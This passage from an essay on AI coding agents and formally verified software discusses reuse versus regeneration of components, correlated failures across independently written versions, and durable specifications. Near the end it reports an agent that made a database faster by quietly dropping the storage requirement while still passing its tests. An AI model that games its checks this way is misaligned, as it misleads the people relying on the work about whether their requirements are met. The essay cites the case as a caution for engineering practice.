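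*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found the same tendency in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Compared with human developers' changes, AI agents' changes contained more code that repeats existing functions in a different form. Reviewers nevertheless reacted less negatively to the agents' changes.

Duplicating a component does more damage when the original is verified, because the rewritten copy has no proof. A store could provide the short list by putting the specifications of likely components in the agent's instructions. The list alone is not enough, because the agent that had it also searched less. Its reuse rate for library functions not on the list was 50.5%, compared with 58.9% for the agent given no information.

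### One shared fault or many separate ones

Cost is only part of the decision, since a fault in a shared component affects everyone who uses it. Suppose 100 companies each run a payment program, a component has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, and a fault costs each affected company $1 million. The expected total loss is $1 million whether the companies share one component or use 100 independent ones:

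| | One shared component | 100 independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance that at least one company is affected | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | 1% | Practically zero |

The average doesn't show whether companies fail separately or together. Customers can go elsewhere when one company's payments fail, but not when all 100 companies' payments fail at once. An attacker who discovers the shared fault can also use it against every company.

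But a shared component is probably less likely to have a fault, because 100 users give it more scrutiny than one would. If that lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $200,000. One patch also fixes the fault for all users, provided it reaches them all. With separate components, a company that finds a fault can fix it only for itself.

Separate components may also share a fault in software they both depend on. Kiran Gopinathan's blog, kirancodes.me, describes bugs affecting lean-zip, a verified compression library written in Lean. One was in an unverified archive parser. Another was in Lean's runtime system, which other Lean programs also use, so replacing lean-zip with a different Lean library would not have removed it.

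### Why separately written programs fail together

The calculation for independent components assumes that their faults are unrelated. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all versions run together, and the majority's answer is used, relies on the same assumption. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more.

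Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, and on two tests, eight did. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 tests with more than one failure.

More than one programmer made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle one. These programmers forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision.

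Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Compilers and tests may also catch the more unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The students' backgrounds don't explain the shared failures either, since versions from different universities failed together and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

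Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language, and 48 produced a version that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the versions had failed independently.

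The most common mistake was again geometrical. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains them. If the given radius is 6, the correct result is yes, but the faulty programs return no. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in versions from several agent programs.

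Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. A group fails only if at least two of its members fail on the same input, so those 419 failures came from shared mistakes.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and twelve mostly older models. It compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if versions failed independently. Groups of five versions achieved 44% of the expected improvement, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming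 language made only a small one. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a second version would be most useful.

A proof would have exposed the mistake with the circle if the specification asked for the smallest circle. But 100 verified versions generated from one specification share every error in it. Regenerating the code can therefore help against faults the proof doesn't cover, such as timing leaks, but not against a misunderstood requirement. Catching a misunderstood requirement takes a second specification, written by somebody else. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which two formal specifications were written independently and checked mathematically for agreement before the next stage of development.

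### Lasting specifications and disposable code

If people only have to review the specification, and agents can cheaply produce everything else, then the specification is the part worth keeping. The best example of this position is lean-zip, which Kim Morrison at the Lean FRO created with Claude. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude rewrote zlib in Lean. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved this theorem about it, here in simplified form:

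decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte).

The theorem doesn't specify how `compress` works, so an agent can replace the compression method and keep the theorem. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents then repeatedly optimised the library, and that Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

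The theorem alone would not have been enough to guide this work, because a compression function that leaves the data unchanged satisfies it as long as `decompress` does the same. The agents also needed benchmarks to measure speed and size, and tests to confirm that other programs can read the compressed files.

The more complete a component's specification is, the more freely agents can rewrite it. FizzBuzz is a counting game that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had agents write and repeatedly redesign an assembly program that prints this sequence as fast as possible. The final version has 1,053 lines, and one Lean theorem covers every byte it prints with up to 64 threads. Even its slowest run, at 334 gigabytes per second, was faster than the best human-written program on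 the same machine. Nobody needs to understand the code, because the theorem specifies the entire output and anyone can measure the speed.

Adam Langley argues on his blog, ImperialViolet (2026), that once the statement being proved is right, only the existence of a proof matters, so automation may reduce the need to maintain old proofs. StrongDM, which makes access management and security software, treats code as disposable without relying on proofs. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes how StrongDM's engineers write specifications and test scenarios, while agents write, test and ship the code without human review.

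Replacing old code is risky because it often meets requirements that nobody wrote down. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data. The result passed its tests, and it would also have passed verification against a formal specification that omitted storage. Keeping the old version helps because an agent can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a million-line AI rewrite that had an existing version to compare against and now runs on millions of developers' machines.

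De Moura takes the opposing position that everyone should build on the same verified code. He wants a shared, open-source stack that includes cryptography, data structures, storage engines, parsers and compilers. He calls each verified component "a permanent public good" because anyone can audit it, build on it, or replace its implementation while keeping the guarantees. HACL\* shows that makers of widely used products will adopt such components. De Moura also writes that combining verified components guarantees a correct whole, but this claim is too strong because deadlocks and leaks can still appear.

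The two positions overlap, since lean-zip is both part of De Moura's proposed stack and the best example of replaceable code. Both require specifications that last, but they differ over whether most users should run the same implementation. For cryptography and other components with many users and fixed standards, the cost model and the extra scrutiny favour sharing one implementation. Separate code makes more sense for a small function with few users, because adapting and maintaining a shared component may take more work than a new proof.

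### Signs that point to each option

An agent can observe most of what it needs for this choice before it commits to much work. The table starts with the option that changes the least:

| What the agent observes | Option | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The code matches its hash, and all five conditions hold | Reuse the code and proof | Rerun the proof checker |
| The proof fails after a tool update or a small edit, but the invariants still hold | Repair | Set a limit on the cost, such as the estimated cost of a new proof |
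| The specification still fits, but the code is too slow or in the wrong language, or the repair has exceeded its limit | Keep the specification and regenerate the rest | Keep the old version and compare results |
| The postcondition doesn't give callers what they need, the written requirement has changed, or the specification rejects a known right answer | Start afresh | Have people review the new specification before any agent writes a proof |
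| The component fits, but a single fault would stop many critical systems at once | Reuse it and add a second version | Use a different model and a separately written specification |
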